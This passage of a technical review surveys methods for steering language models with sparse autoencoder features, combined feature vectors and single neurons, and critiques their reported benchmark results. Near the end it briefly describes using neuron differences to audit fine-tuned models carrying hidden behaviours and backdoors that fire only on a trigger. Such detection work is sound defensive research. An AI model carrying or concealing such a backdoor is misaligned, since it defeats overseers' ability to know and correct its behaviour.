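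The features for computer code are better evidence of precise control. One was active on many kinds of programming error. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. When they set it to five times its maximum and gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. These effects are narrow and easy to check, and someone who knew only the features' labels could have predicted them. But the researchers picked these cases as illustrations, and they don't report how often a feature with a sensible label had no effect.

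Interesting results usually required setting the feature above its maximum value in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related features are normally active together, so a single feature needs a larger value to compensate for the others. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

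They also compared seven features with difference-in-means vectors for the same concepts. In two cases the vectors steered about as well as the features, but in the other five, including sycophancy and code errors, only the feature steered usefully. This is weak evidence that features steer better, because the researchers chose cases where feature steering had already worked and built each vector from a handful of examples. Braun's results suggest that a stable vector usually takes 100 pairs or more. The researchers expected that ordinary vectors might do as well or better with more examples. They thought features were valuable mainly because they can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

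### Features that detect and features that act

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but steering depends on the feature's effect on the output, which can be different. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" but, when amplified, promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". The researchers used an AI agent to describe what activates features in Gemma 2 2B and how those features affect the output. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, the two meanings differed for 70.7%.

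Statistics based on activity can mislead in the same way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by the size of a coefficient estimated from their activity, then steered with them. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect and had the wrong sign in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the experiment, so it is a poor guide for choosing a feature. The test used very weak steering, and the results may not carry over to strong interventions.

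Arad and colleagues proposed two scores to separate features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, which the researchers find by applying the logit lens to that direction as if it were an activation. For a feature about hair, the list begins with variants of the word "hair".

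The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens in its own list. The researchers collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where it is most active. If $T$ is this set of tokens and $\ell$ is the list, then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether turning the feature up makes the model produce those tokens. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature by a large factor of 10. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary contains $|V|$ tokens, they compute

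$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The rank barely affects the score. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank below 100th, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its probability would be multiplied by at least 0.999. The unsteered term is also close to zero on a neutral prompt. The output score is therefore roughly the highest probability that the steered model gives to any token on the list. Computing it takes one run of the model, which is about six seconds per feature on a single GPU.

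Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The hair feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that scored highly on both often promoted words that go with the concept instead of words for the concept itself. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about lenses.

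In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues tested, features in the first half of the layers mostly detected input, and those in the last third mostly changed output. Features in between tended to score low on both. This is a little surprising, since Templeton and colleagues got their results from a middle layer. Perhaps the more abstract features in the middle layers don't correspond to any list of 20 tokens, so they could steer well despite a low output score.

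Activity can still be a useful guide if a developer first rules out features that are active on everything. Wong and colleagues wanted features for particular languages, but found that most features active on text in a language such as Polish were responding to punctuation, spacing and the like. They removed every feature that was also active on random sequences of tokens. The method needed about 100 sentences and typically left fewer than five features per language. Removing a language's top two features from the model's activations made its predictions worse only in that language, except for English, where the removal had almost no effect. Steering with the remaining features gave the best average results of the methods they compared for making a model translate into an unnamed target language.

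### What filtering improves and what it leaves out

Arad and colleagues report that steering improves two- to threefold after they discard features with low output scores. In their first test, they had the model continue 50 neutral openings and counted how many of the feature's 20 tokens appeared. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 per text with all features to 1.1–1.4 with only those scoring above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same 20 tokens.

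Arad and colleagues also tested the filtered features on AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues in which an LLM judge rates the presence of the concept, the fluency of the text and its relevance to the instruction. The filtered features scored about three times as high as the SAE features in the original AxBench results. Only part of that gain came from filtering, because their rerun without any filter also scored higher than the original. Compared with that rerun, the best filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

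The filter also narrows the set of concepts that can be steered. Even a lenient threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. If a dictionary's only formality feature is among them, the developer has no feature left for steering formality, and the higher average for the remaining features doesn't help with that. Part of the improvement comes from dropping difficult concepts from the test, so a fair comparison with another method needs to use the same reduced set of concepts.

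The concepts that remain are probably not a random sample either. To score well, a feature has to make one of its 20 words likely immediately after "In my experience,". A feature for hair or crime can do this easily, but one that makes a whole reply more formal or more honest may have no such word, and so score low even if it steers well. The score also comes from a single prompt, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that steering effects can vary with context.

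*From Input to Output* accounts for lost concepts by measuring steering quality at different levels of coverage, the share of concepts that remain after filtering. Across the whole range, selecting features with the agent's descriptions did 30.5% better than selecting them by output score. But the agent uses about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature, while the output score needs only a single run, so the agent is better suited to checking a few candidates than to searching a dictionary of millions.

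### Whether more interpretable features steer better

The case for steering with SAE features depends on the assumption that directions people can understand are also good for control. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having an LLM judge describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with the AxBench ratings.

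Interpretability and steering performance were only weakly related across SAEs. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.298. This means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and indistinguishable from zero among those with 500 or more. These figures compare whole SAEs by their average scores, so they don't establish whether a clearly interpretable feature steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE.

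Wang and colleagues then proposed another way to select features. It measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token, using the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Features with the largest change in either direction rank highest. Unlike the output score, this measure ignores which tokens became more likely, so a feature can rank highly for a strong effect that has nothing to do with its label. It nevertheless selected better features on all three models:

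| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The scale runs from 0 to 2, so all these scores are low. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.52% figure may come from averaging the gains of individual SAEs. The procedure also tried several groups of top-ranked features on each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the result. All the SAEs were from middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found that output scores tend to be low, so this was not the most favourable setting for their method.

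After selection, the correlation with interpretability disappeared (−0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or possibly harmful, among the features that steer best. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because this correlation uses the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that steered well from the start has less room for a large percentage improvement, which could hide a real relationship. The safer reading is that interpretability gives a developer a slight reason to prefer one SAE over another but doesn't replace testing the feature.

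### Split features and their neighbours

Sometimes the dictionary has no single feature for the concept. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. A developer steering towards San Francisco with the largest SAE has to choose one of the eleven or use several at once. If formality split in the same way, one feature might cover legal prose and another polite letters, and neither would make a birthday message generally more formal.

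A smaller dictionary avoids some of the splitting but leaves out more concepts. Even the largest SAE, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. About 65% of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

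Splitting also makes useful features harder to find. Many methods rank features by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, then combine the top ones, often a hundred or more, into one vector. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) argues that this misses useful features, because some fragments of a split concept rank highly and others don't. In one test, the researchers kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from slightly further down the ranking. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

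Their remedy starts from the highest-ranked features and adds each one's nearest neighbours, the features whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to it. Each neighbour's contribution is weighted by that similarity. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, this improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama's text less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, mostly by small amounts.

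It is less clear that the neighbours are fragments of the same concept. In the examples that Liu, Wang and Zou give for reducing toxicity, a feature for anger has neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotions, which makes sense, but the similarities are only about 0.2. A feature for medical test results has a much closer neighbour, at 0.44, but that neighbour is labelled as a feature for punctuation marks. In these examples, weighting by similarity would favour the neighbour that seems unrelated, although the labels may be wrong. In a direct comparison, neighbours worked better than randomly chosen features by about 2 to 6 points, so their directions contain useful information. For someone looking for a single feature, it is worth testing a promising feature's neighbours as well, since the feature that responds most strongly to the examples may not steer best.

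## Building a steering vector from several chosen features

Steering with a clean formality feature still raised the business reading of the birthday chat from 0 to 1.2, because the formality and business directions overlap. A developer who knew how strongly each vector changes each concept could pick one that changes formality but not business. Several methods try to do this in real models by choosing a set of features, estimating how a vector will affect them, and building the vector from those estimates. They usually beat the difference-in-means vector in their developers' tests, but most of those tests checked little more than whether the wanted topic appeared in readable text.

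### Solving the worked example

Write the steering vector as $(x_1, x_2)$. The developer wants the formality reading to rise by 2 and the business reading to stay where it is:

$$x_1 = 2, \qquad 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 = 0.$$

The solution is $(2, -1.5)$. Here is how it compares with the earlier vectors on the birthday chat:

| Vector added | Formality reading | Business reading | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
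| Difference in means, (3.2, 1.6) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Clean feature, (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Solved vector, (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The solved vector removes the side effect, but it has length 2.5 instead of 2, so it moves the activation further from its normal range. The required length grows with the overlap between the two directions. If their dot product is $c$, the length is $2/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 6.4 at $c = 0.95$. Closely related concepts are often the ones a developer most wants to separate, and separating them exactly takes the longest vectors.

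The solution also depends on how later layers read the activation. If a layer reads business with (0, 1.25), the direction that ignores formality, the clean feature has no side effect, but the solved vector reads as −1.9 units of business. So a developer can't work out what to cancel from the SAE's directions alone, without measuring the vectors' effects.

### Measuring what a vector does to the text

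Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how a steering vector changes the text a model writes. They had Gemma 2 2B write 896 short continuations with a vector added at layer 12, ran the texts back through the model up to that layer, and encoded the activations with an SAE of 16,384 features. The vector's effect on each feature is the feature's average value on this text minus its average on unsteered text.

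The measurements can reveal effects that a feature's label doesn't suggest. In an example the researchers picked to show this, a feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. The features that rose included "the number two" and "last digit of a year". The largest rise, more than three times the next, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. A list of these effects describes a steering vector better than the label of the feature it came from, although some of the listed features have no clear meaning.

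### From measured effects to a steering vector

To predict the effects of new vectors, Chalnev and colleagues took 50,000 feature directions from a larger SAE, measured the effect of each, and fitted a linear map:

$$\hat y = xM + b.$$

Here $x$ is a steering vector of length 1 and $\hat y$ is the predicted change in every feature. $M$ has one column per feature, and $b$ is the part of the change that doesn't depend on which vector is added.

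Solving for the $x$ whose predicted effects come closest to the desired ones, as in the worked example, performed poorly in tests. The researchers tested vectors on nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, by having the model continue "I think" for 32 tokens. An LLM judge rated each text from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the topic and from 0 to 1 on how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings. This method, which uses a pseudoinverse, scored 0.120 on average, compared with 0.217 for an ordinary difference-in-means vector. One likely reason is that a Gemma 2 2B activation has 2,304 numbers, far too few to set 16,384 features independently. Another is the length problem from the worked example, since real SAEs contain many overlapping features and the estimates in $M$ are noisy.

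SAE-targeted steering, the method they adopted, uses a much simpler formula. For target feature $j$, with $M_j$ for its column in the map, the vector is

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert},$$

rescaled to length 1. It scored 0.360. The column $M_j$ is the direction that raises the target feature most according to the map, and the formula ignores the predicted effects on all other features. In the worked example, where $b$ is zero, it would simply return the clean formality direction, business side effect included.

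Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the protection against side effects comes from how they collected the data. They scaled each of the 50,000 vectors until the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rose by 0.5. Suppose two vectors raise formality equally at the same strength, but one disrupts the text twice as much. The disruptive vector reaches the limit at a lower strength, so its recorded effect on formality is smaller, and the fitted column points more towards the less disruptive one. This penalises vectors that disrupt the text in general, but it wouldn't penalise one that made the model write fluent business memos.

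The subtracted term $Mb$ is meant to cancel changes common to all steering. Subtracting it made the text slightly more coherent than unsteered text, according to the judge. But steering with this term alone put a proper noun in almost every continuation, and the researchers suspect that the judge may have given higher scores to text with proper nouns. A fairer comparison would also subtract $Mb$ from the difference-in-means vector.

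On Gemma 2 2B, SAE-targeted steering scored best on seven of the nine topics. Its lead was largest for London, where it scored 0.54, against 0.05 for the difference-in-means vector and 0.01 for the SAE feature's own direction. When applied too strongly, the London vector produced only fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. On Gemma 2 9B, the average lead was smaller, at 0.338 against 0.253, and the difference-in-means vector scored best on four topics. That model's SAE had no feature for London alone, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities and the United Kingdom.

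### Feature Guided Activation Additions, step by step

SAE-targeted steering needs a person to pick the target feature. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, automated the choice and allowed several targets at once. Their method, FGAA, starts from positive and negative examples, like a difference-in-means vector, but takes the difference between feature values:

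$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} f(h(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} f(h(x)).$$

$X^+$ and $X^-$ are the two sets of examples, and $f(h(x))$ is the list of feature values for example $x$, averaged over its tokens. The order of encoding and subtracting matters. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues that encoding a finished steering vector with an SAE can be misleading. One problem is that the encoder replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature that is weaker in the positive examples would disappear if researchers subtracted first, but encoding first gives it a negative entry in $\Delta$.

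Three filters then shorten the list. The first, a density filter, removes features active on more than 1% of tokens, because these tend to dominate the difference without being specific to the task. The second removes features whose strongest activation is on the marker that opens every text. The third keeps only the $n_1$ largest positive entries and the $n_2$ largest negative ones. In practice, the researchers set $n_2$ to zero because the negative entries often made steering worse. The researchers think this is because examples of praise have a lot in common, while examples without praise can be about anything.

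The filtered list $\Delta'$ then goes through the map from SAE-targeted steering, which Soo and colleagues reused without refitting:

$$v = \frac{M\Delta'}{\lVert M\Delta' \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}.$$

$M\Delta'$ is a weighted sum of the columns for the chosen features. If only one feature passes the filters, the result is the SAE-targeted vector for that feature. The researchers scale $v$ to length 1, multiply it by the steering strength and add it at every token.

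In the worked example, the formal letters would give $\Delta$ two units of formality and two of business. This improves on the difference-in-means vector because a developer can see "business" in the list and delete it. The filters wouldn't delete it automatically, since a business feature is probably rare enough to pass the density filter and has one of the largest entries. Lists from real models also need human judgement. For praise on the 2B model, the feature with the largest entry was labelled as sentence starters and transitional phrases, ahead of one for positive feedback, and mathematical notation came fifth.

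### Scores on nine topics

Soo and colleagues used the same nine topics, the same opening and the same kind of score. The averages were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Direction of one SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA more than doubled the score of the difference-in-means vector on the smaller model and scored best on eight of the nine topics. On the larger model it scored best on only four, including London, where its lead was 0.002. The difference-in-means vector scored best on anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories.

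Most of FGAA's advantage seems to come from the map rather than from combining features. Its vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the SAE-targeted vectors on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model. Both formulas subtract the same term, which would give even unrelated targets a similarity of about 0.5, but the measured values are still much higher. The clearest case for using several features is praise on the 2B model, where the two vectors differed most and the score rose from 0.27 to 0.59.

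For anger on the 9B model, FGAA selected a single feature, the same one a person had picked for SAE-targeted steering. The two vectors were identical but scored 0.212 and 0.236, so a difference of about 0.02 on one topic is clearly within the noise. One topic, love, accounts for over half of FGAA's lead over SAE-targeted steering on the larger model.

FGAA also had a setting, $n_1$, that the other methods lacked and that the researchers fitted to the test. They tried values from 1 to 8 on each of the nine topics and kept the best for each. The difference-in-means vector may also have been at a disadvantage, because the example sets printed in the paper contain ten positive and ten negative texts, far fewer than a stable vector usually needs.

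### What strong steering costs

All four methods damaged the 2B model's general abilities in much the same way. Perplexity on ordinary web text began to climb at a steering strength of about 40. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, stayed close to normal at strengths below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so by that point the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

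The strength that gives the best topic score can also be high enough to damage the model's performance. Soo and colleagues list 80 as the optimal strength for the topic of love on the 2B model. At that setting the model writes fluent sentences about weddings and crushes, but the average curves suggest it would answer fewer knowledge questions correctly.

### Whether the control is precise

The main test by Soo and colleagues can't establish their claim that the vectors are precise, because each text was a 33-token continuation of "I think". That prompt contains no request, so the test can't show whether a steered model still does what a user asks. A wedding vector that turned every conversation towards weddings would still get a perfect score. The test also didn't measure related changes, such as whether a conspiracy vector makes the model more political in general.

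The paper also supports its claim of precision with results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Weak steering with the other three methods slightly raised scores, while FGAA left them stable. The researchers suggest that the other vectors act partly as helpful noise and that FGAA's is better targeted. They used only the first ten questions in each category and vectors for three topics, so the small rise could easily be chance.

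The paper had no prompting baseline either. Both models continue text well, so starting them with a sentence about a wedding would probably have produced more text about weddings without weakening their abilities. FGAA is therefore a better way to find a topic vector on these two models, at the one layer where a fitted map was publicly available. The results don't show whether the vector would make a reply formal without also turning it into a business reply.

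### Steering Target Atoms

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, did include prompts and tested a more practical goal, stopping models from writing harmful text. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, does not use the map. For each feature, it measures how much the average value and the frequency of activation differ between safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. The vector combines the features that pass a threshold on both differences, each weighted by its difference in average value.

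The resulting vector is closely related to the difference-in-means vector. If the researchers kept every feature, the weighted sum would be the difference between two average SAE reconstructions, which is the difference-in-means vector without the part the SAE fails to capture. They set both thresholds at the top 35% of values in the main experiments, so the vector probably contains too many features for anyone to check its meaning by reading a short list of labels.

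The table gives the average share of safe outputs on two safety datasets, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers gave both steering vectors the same length.

| Model | Safe: unsteered | Safe: difference in means | Safe: Target Atoms | Maths: unsteered | Maths: difference in means | Maths: Target Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 60.0% | 79.9% | 83.5% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 65.1% |
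| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 83.9% | 95.1% | 97.6% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 39.4% |

Steering Target Atoms was the safest method on all three models, while the better of two prompts reached only 63%, 89% and 61% safety. Steering Target Atoms gained 1.5 to 3.6 points of safety over the difference-in-means vector but lost 3.5 to 5 points in maths. Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor because an average score falls by less than two points. That average combines the maths and MMLU accuracies, in percent, with a fluency score of about 4 or 5, which hardly changes and so dilutes the loss.

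Removing the threshold on the difference in value changed almost nothing. Removing the frequency threshold lowered the base Gemma model's safety score from 83.5% to 81.2% and raised its maths score from 65.1% to 68.9%. Since the frequency threshold both improves safety and harms maths, it seems to make the steering stronger rather than more selective. A difference-in-means vector at a slightly higher strength might well gain safety and lose maths in a similar way. On a different behaviour, preferring immediate rewards to larger later ones, the feature-based vector and the difference-in-means vector tied.

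Liu and colleagues reran the method on two smaller models as a baseline for their work on neighbouring features. On Llama 2 7B, it beat the difference-in-means vector by about 6 points at resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge and by 4 at avoiding toxic text, and tied on sentiment. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 7 points better on sentiment and 3 points better on toxicity, but about 1 point worse on knowledge conflicts. No selection method improved steadily as they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500. On the toxicity task, using ten times as many features lowered success by 1 to 3 points for all four methods they tried.

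The advantage may also depend on whether the behaviour concerns content or form. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025), difference-in-means vectors were more accurate than SAE steering at making a model write JSON, a structured data format, or use only lowercase letters. A format affects every token, so perhaps no small set of features covers it.

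### Optimising the amounts

The methods so far weight each feature by how it differs between two sets of examples, regardless of which other features are in the vector. If two chosen features overlap, the vector pushes twice in roughly the same direction. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses the joint solution from the worked example. The method adds features one at a time and recomputes the best amounts for all of them together after each addition. It aims to make each feature active about as often as it is in the target texts, and it excludes any feature that would take the model too far from a reference set of ordinary text. To predict the effects, Morise passes the vector through the SAE's own encoder. This takes far less compute than generating text for 50,000 vectors, but it assumes that the SAE predicts what the model will do.

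In the main test, the model asks one question about a topic, and steering determines the kind of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. This tests control better than a topic score does, because the output must remain a well-formed question on the given topic while its purpose changes. On Gemma 2 9B, steering did better than a prompt on five of the seven kinds. It produced questions about scope 92.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the prompt, but the prompt did better on questions about criteria, at 97.5% compared with 80%. These are the best results across several strengths, two limits and two layers, and a prompt that succeeds only a quarter of the time could probably be improved too. The vectors needed at least 10,000 example texts for each kind of question.

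Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, compute a new edit for every input. They steer attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads from, and train one SAE per head. For each class $k$ of output they average the feature values of example texts to get a prototype $c_k$. The model first writes an unsteered answer with feature values $z$. The method then adjusts $z$ in small steps to raise the probability of the target class $T$,

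$$P_T = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_T\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2}}, \qquad \nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k\, c_k\Big).$$

The gradient on the right points towards the target prototype from a weighted average of all the prototypes, in which those most similar to $z$ have the largest weights. With only two classes, it simplifies to $2(1-P_T)(c_T - c_{\text{other}})$. This is a difference-in-means vector in feature space, and its strength falls to zero as $P_T$ approaches 1. Its direction depends on the input only when there are three or more classes.

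Each model was fine-tuned on mazes written as text, then tested on finding a path through one. A program can check whether the path is valid and whether it is the shortest, safest or longest. For safe paths on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a difference-in-means vector in the residual stream and 3.7% for a prompt with examples. But the same optimisation without an SAE reached 14.8%. Across the nine combinations of model and goal, the SAE added 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. On two of the three models, steering with the difference-in-means vector also led to paths that broke the maze's rules less often.

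The SAE helped more when the goal was to set the intellectual level of feedback on student code, on a six-level scale from recalling facts to creating something new. One LLM judge recognised the intended level in 25.4% of replies with the SAE and 21.1% without it. The researchers also tested sparsity directly by training otherwise identical autoencoders with a penalty that doesn't produce sparse features. Edits towards one class with these autoencoders shifted up to 4.9 times as much relative to the untargeted classes as edits with the sparse ones. This is the most direct evidence among these methods that sparse features make an edit more selective, but the test measured distances between feature values, not changes in the text.

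## Steering through single neurons and model components

All the feature-based methods need an SAE trained for the model. But a model already contains a large set of fixed directions, because each neuron in a feed-forward layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Several studies from late 2026 dispute the long-held view that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful for steering. Two methods from February 2026 take a similar approach with other small parts of a model.

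### A neuron's output vector

In most current models, a feed-forward neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the vector $x$ entering its layer:

$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x).$$

Here $g_n$ and $u_n$ are learned directions. SiLU acts as a gate that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The layer then adds $\sum_n a_n w_n$ to the residual stream, where $w_n$ is the output vector of neuron $n$, one column of the layer's last weight matrix.

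The context determines $a_n$ but doesn't change $w_n$, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A developer can steer with it by adding $\alpha w_n$ to the activation, without averaging examples or training a dictionary. This bypasses the gate, so if a neuron normally adds formality only after an opening like "Dear Sir", steering adds it to the birthday chat too.

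Developers need to check the sign when they steer with a neuron's output vector, because the neuron adds $-w_n$ when the gate is open and $u_n \cdot x$ is negative. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" this way, so adding its output vector at a positive strength would push the model away from "John".

Neuron vectors are also subject to superposition. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, but their output vectors have only 4,096 dimensions, so many of the vectors must overlap.

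### Are neurons too mixed to use?

The best-known evidence against treating single neurons as units of meaning is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Shone and Dunlap (2026) list three objections from earlier work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, a model can represent the same concept differently in different layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

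Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. The "John" neuron is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about John the Evangelist. These inputs have almost nothing in common, but the neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

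For steering, it makes sense to examine a neuron's output, since the developer sets the activation and what normally triggers the neuron no longer matters. But a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute one when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The sampled cases also come from the model's ordinary operation, and strong steering could amplify a second concept that is faint in them.

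Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a developer has some freedom to add a neuron's vector at a layer other than its own. They also found that facts are distributed across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. Switching off one neuron is therefore a poor way to remove a fact.

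Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire reached a similar view of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. An LLM judge given a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are mixed.

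Their co-author Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the result for an image model doesn't establish what neurons do in language models.

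Other researchers use single neurons as a starting point for finding better features. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) convert a neuron's weights into scores for every token in the vocabulary and measure their kurtosis, which is high when a few scores stand far out from the rest. Neurons that represent one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis. Their method rotates a neuron's weights to find directions with even higher kurtosis, which would be unnecessary if every neuron already represented a single concept. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes features built from small groups of neurons that are active together. These features steered better than both SAE features and difference-in-means vectors on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Single neurons may therefore not be the best unit for steering, even if they are interpretable.

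### How well neuron vectors steer

A developer needs a way to search a model's hundreds of thousands of neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model they had fine-tuned to do this. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures, but they cover when a neuron is active, not what it does to the model's output. For example, the description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. SAE labels are unreliable for steering for the same reason.

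Shone and Dunlap therefore selected neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, its automated description, and a reading of its output vector with a tool called the J-lens. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the choice. In open-weight models, the selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap call a method trained if it needs a dictionary or labelled examples, so the term includes ordinary steering vectors.

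A tie is a good result for vectors that need neither, but it doesn't make them a strong form of control, because prompting beat both SAE features and averaged vectors in Wu and colleagues' tests. The same neurons were less competitive at detecting harmful text. They generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Individual neurons can also be used to audit a model in a way that an averaged vector can't. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. Some of their test models had backdoors, which are behaviours that only appear after a particular trigger.

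The *Neuron Persona Library* gives a rough idea of what happens when the neurons used for steering aren't selected. It records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" with each of the model's 442,368 neuron vectors added alone, once in each direction. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus for one neuron in layer 7.

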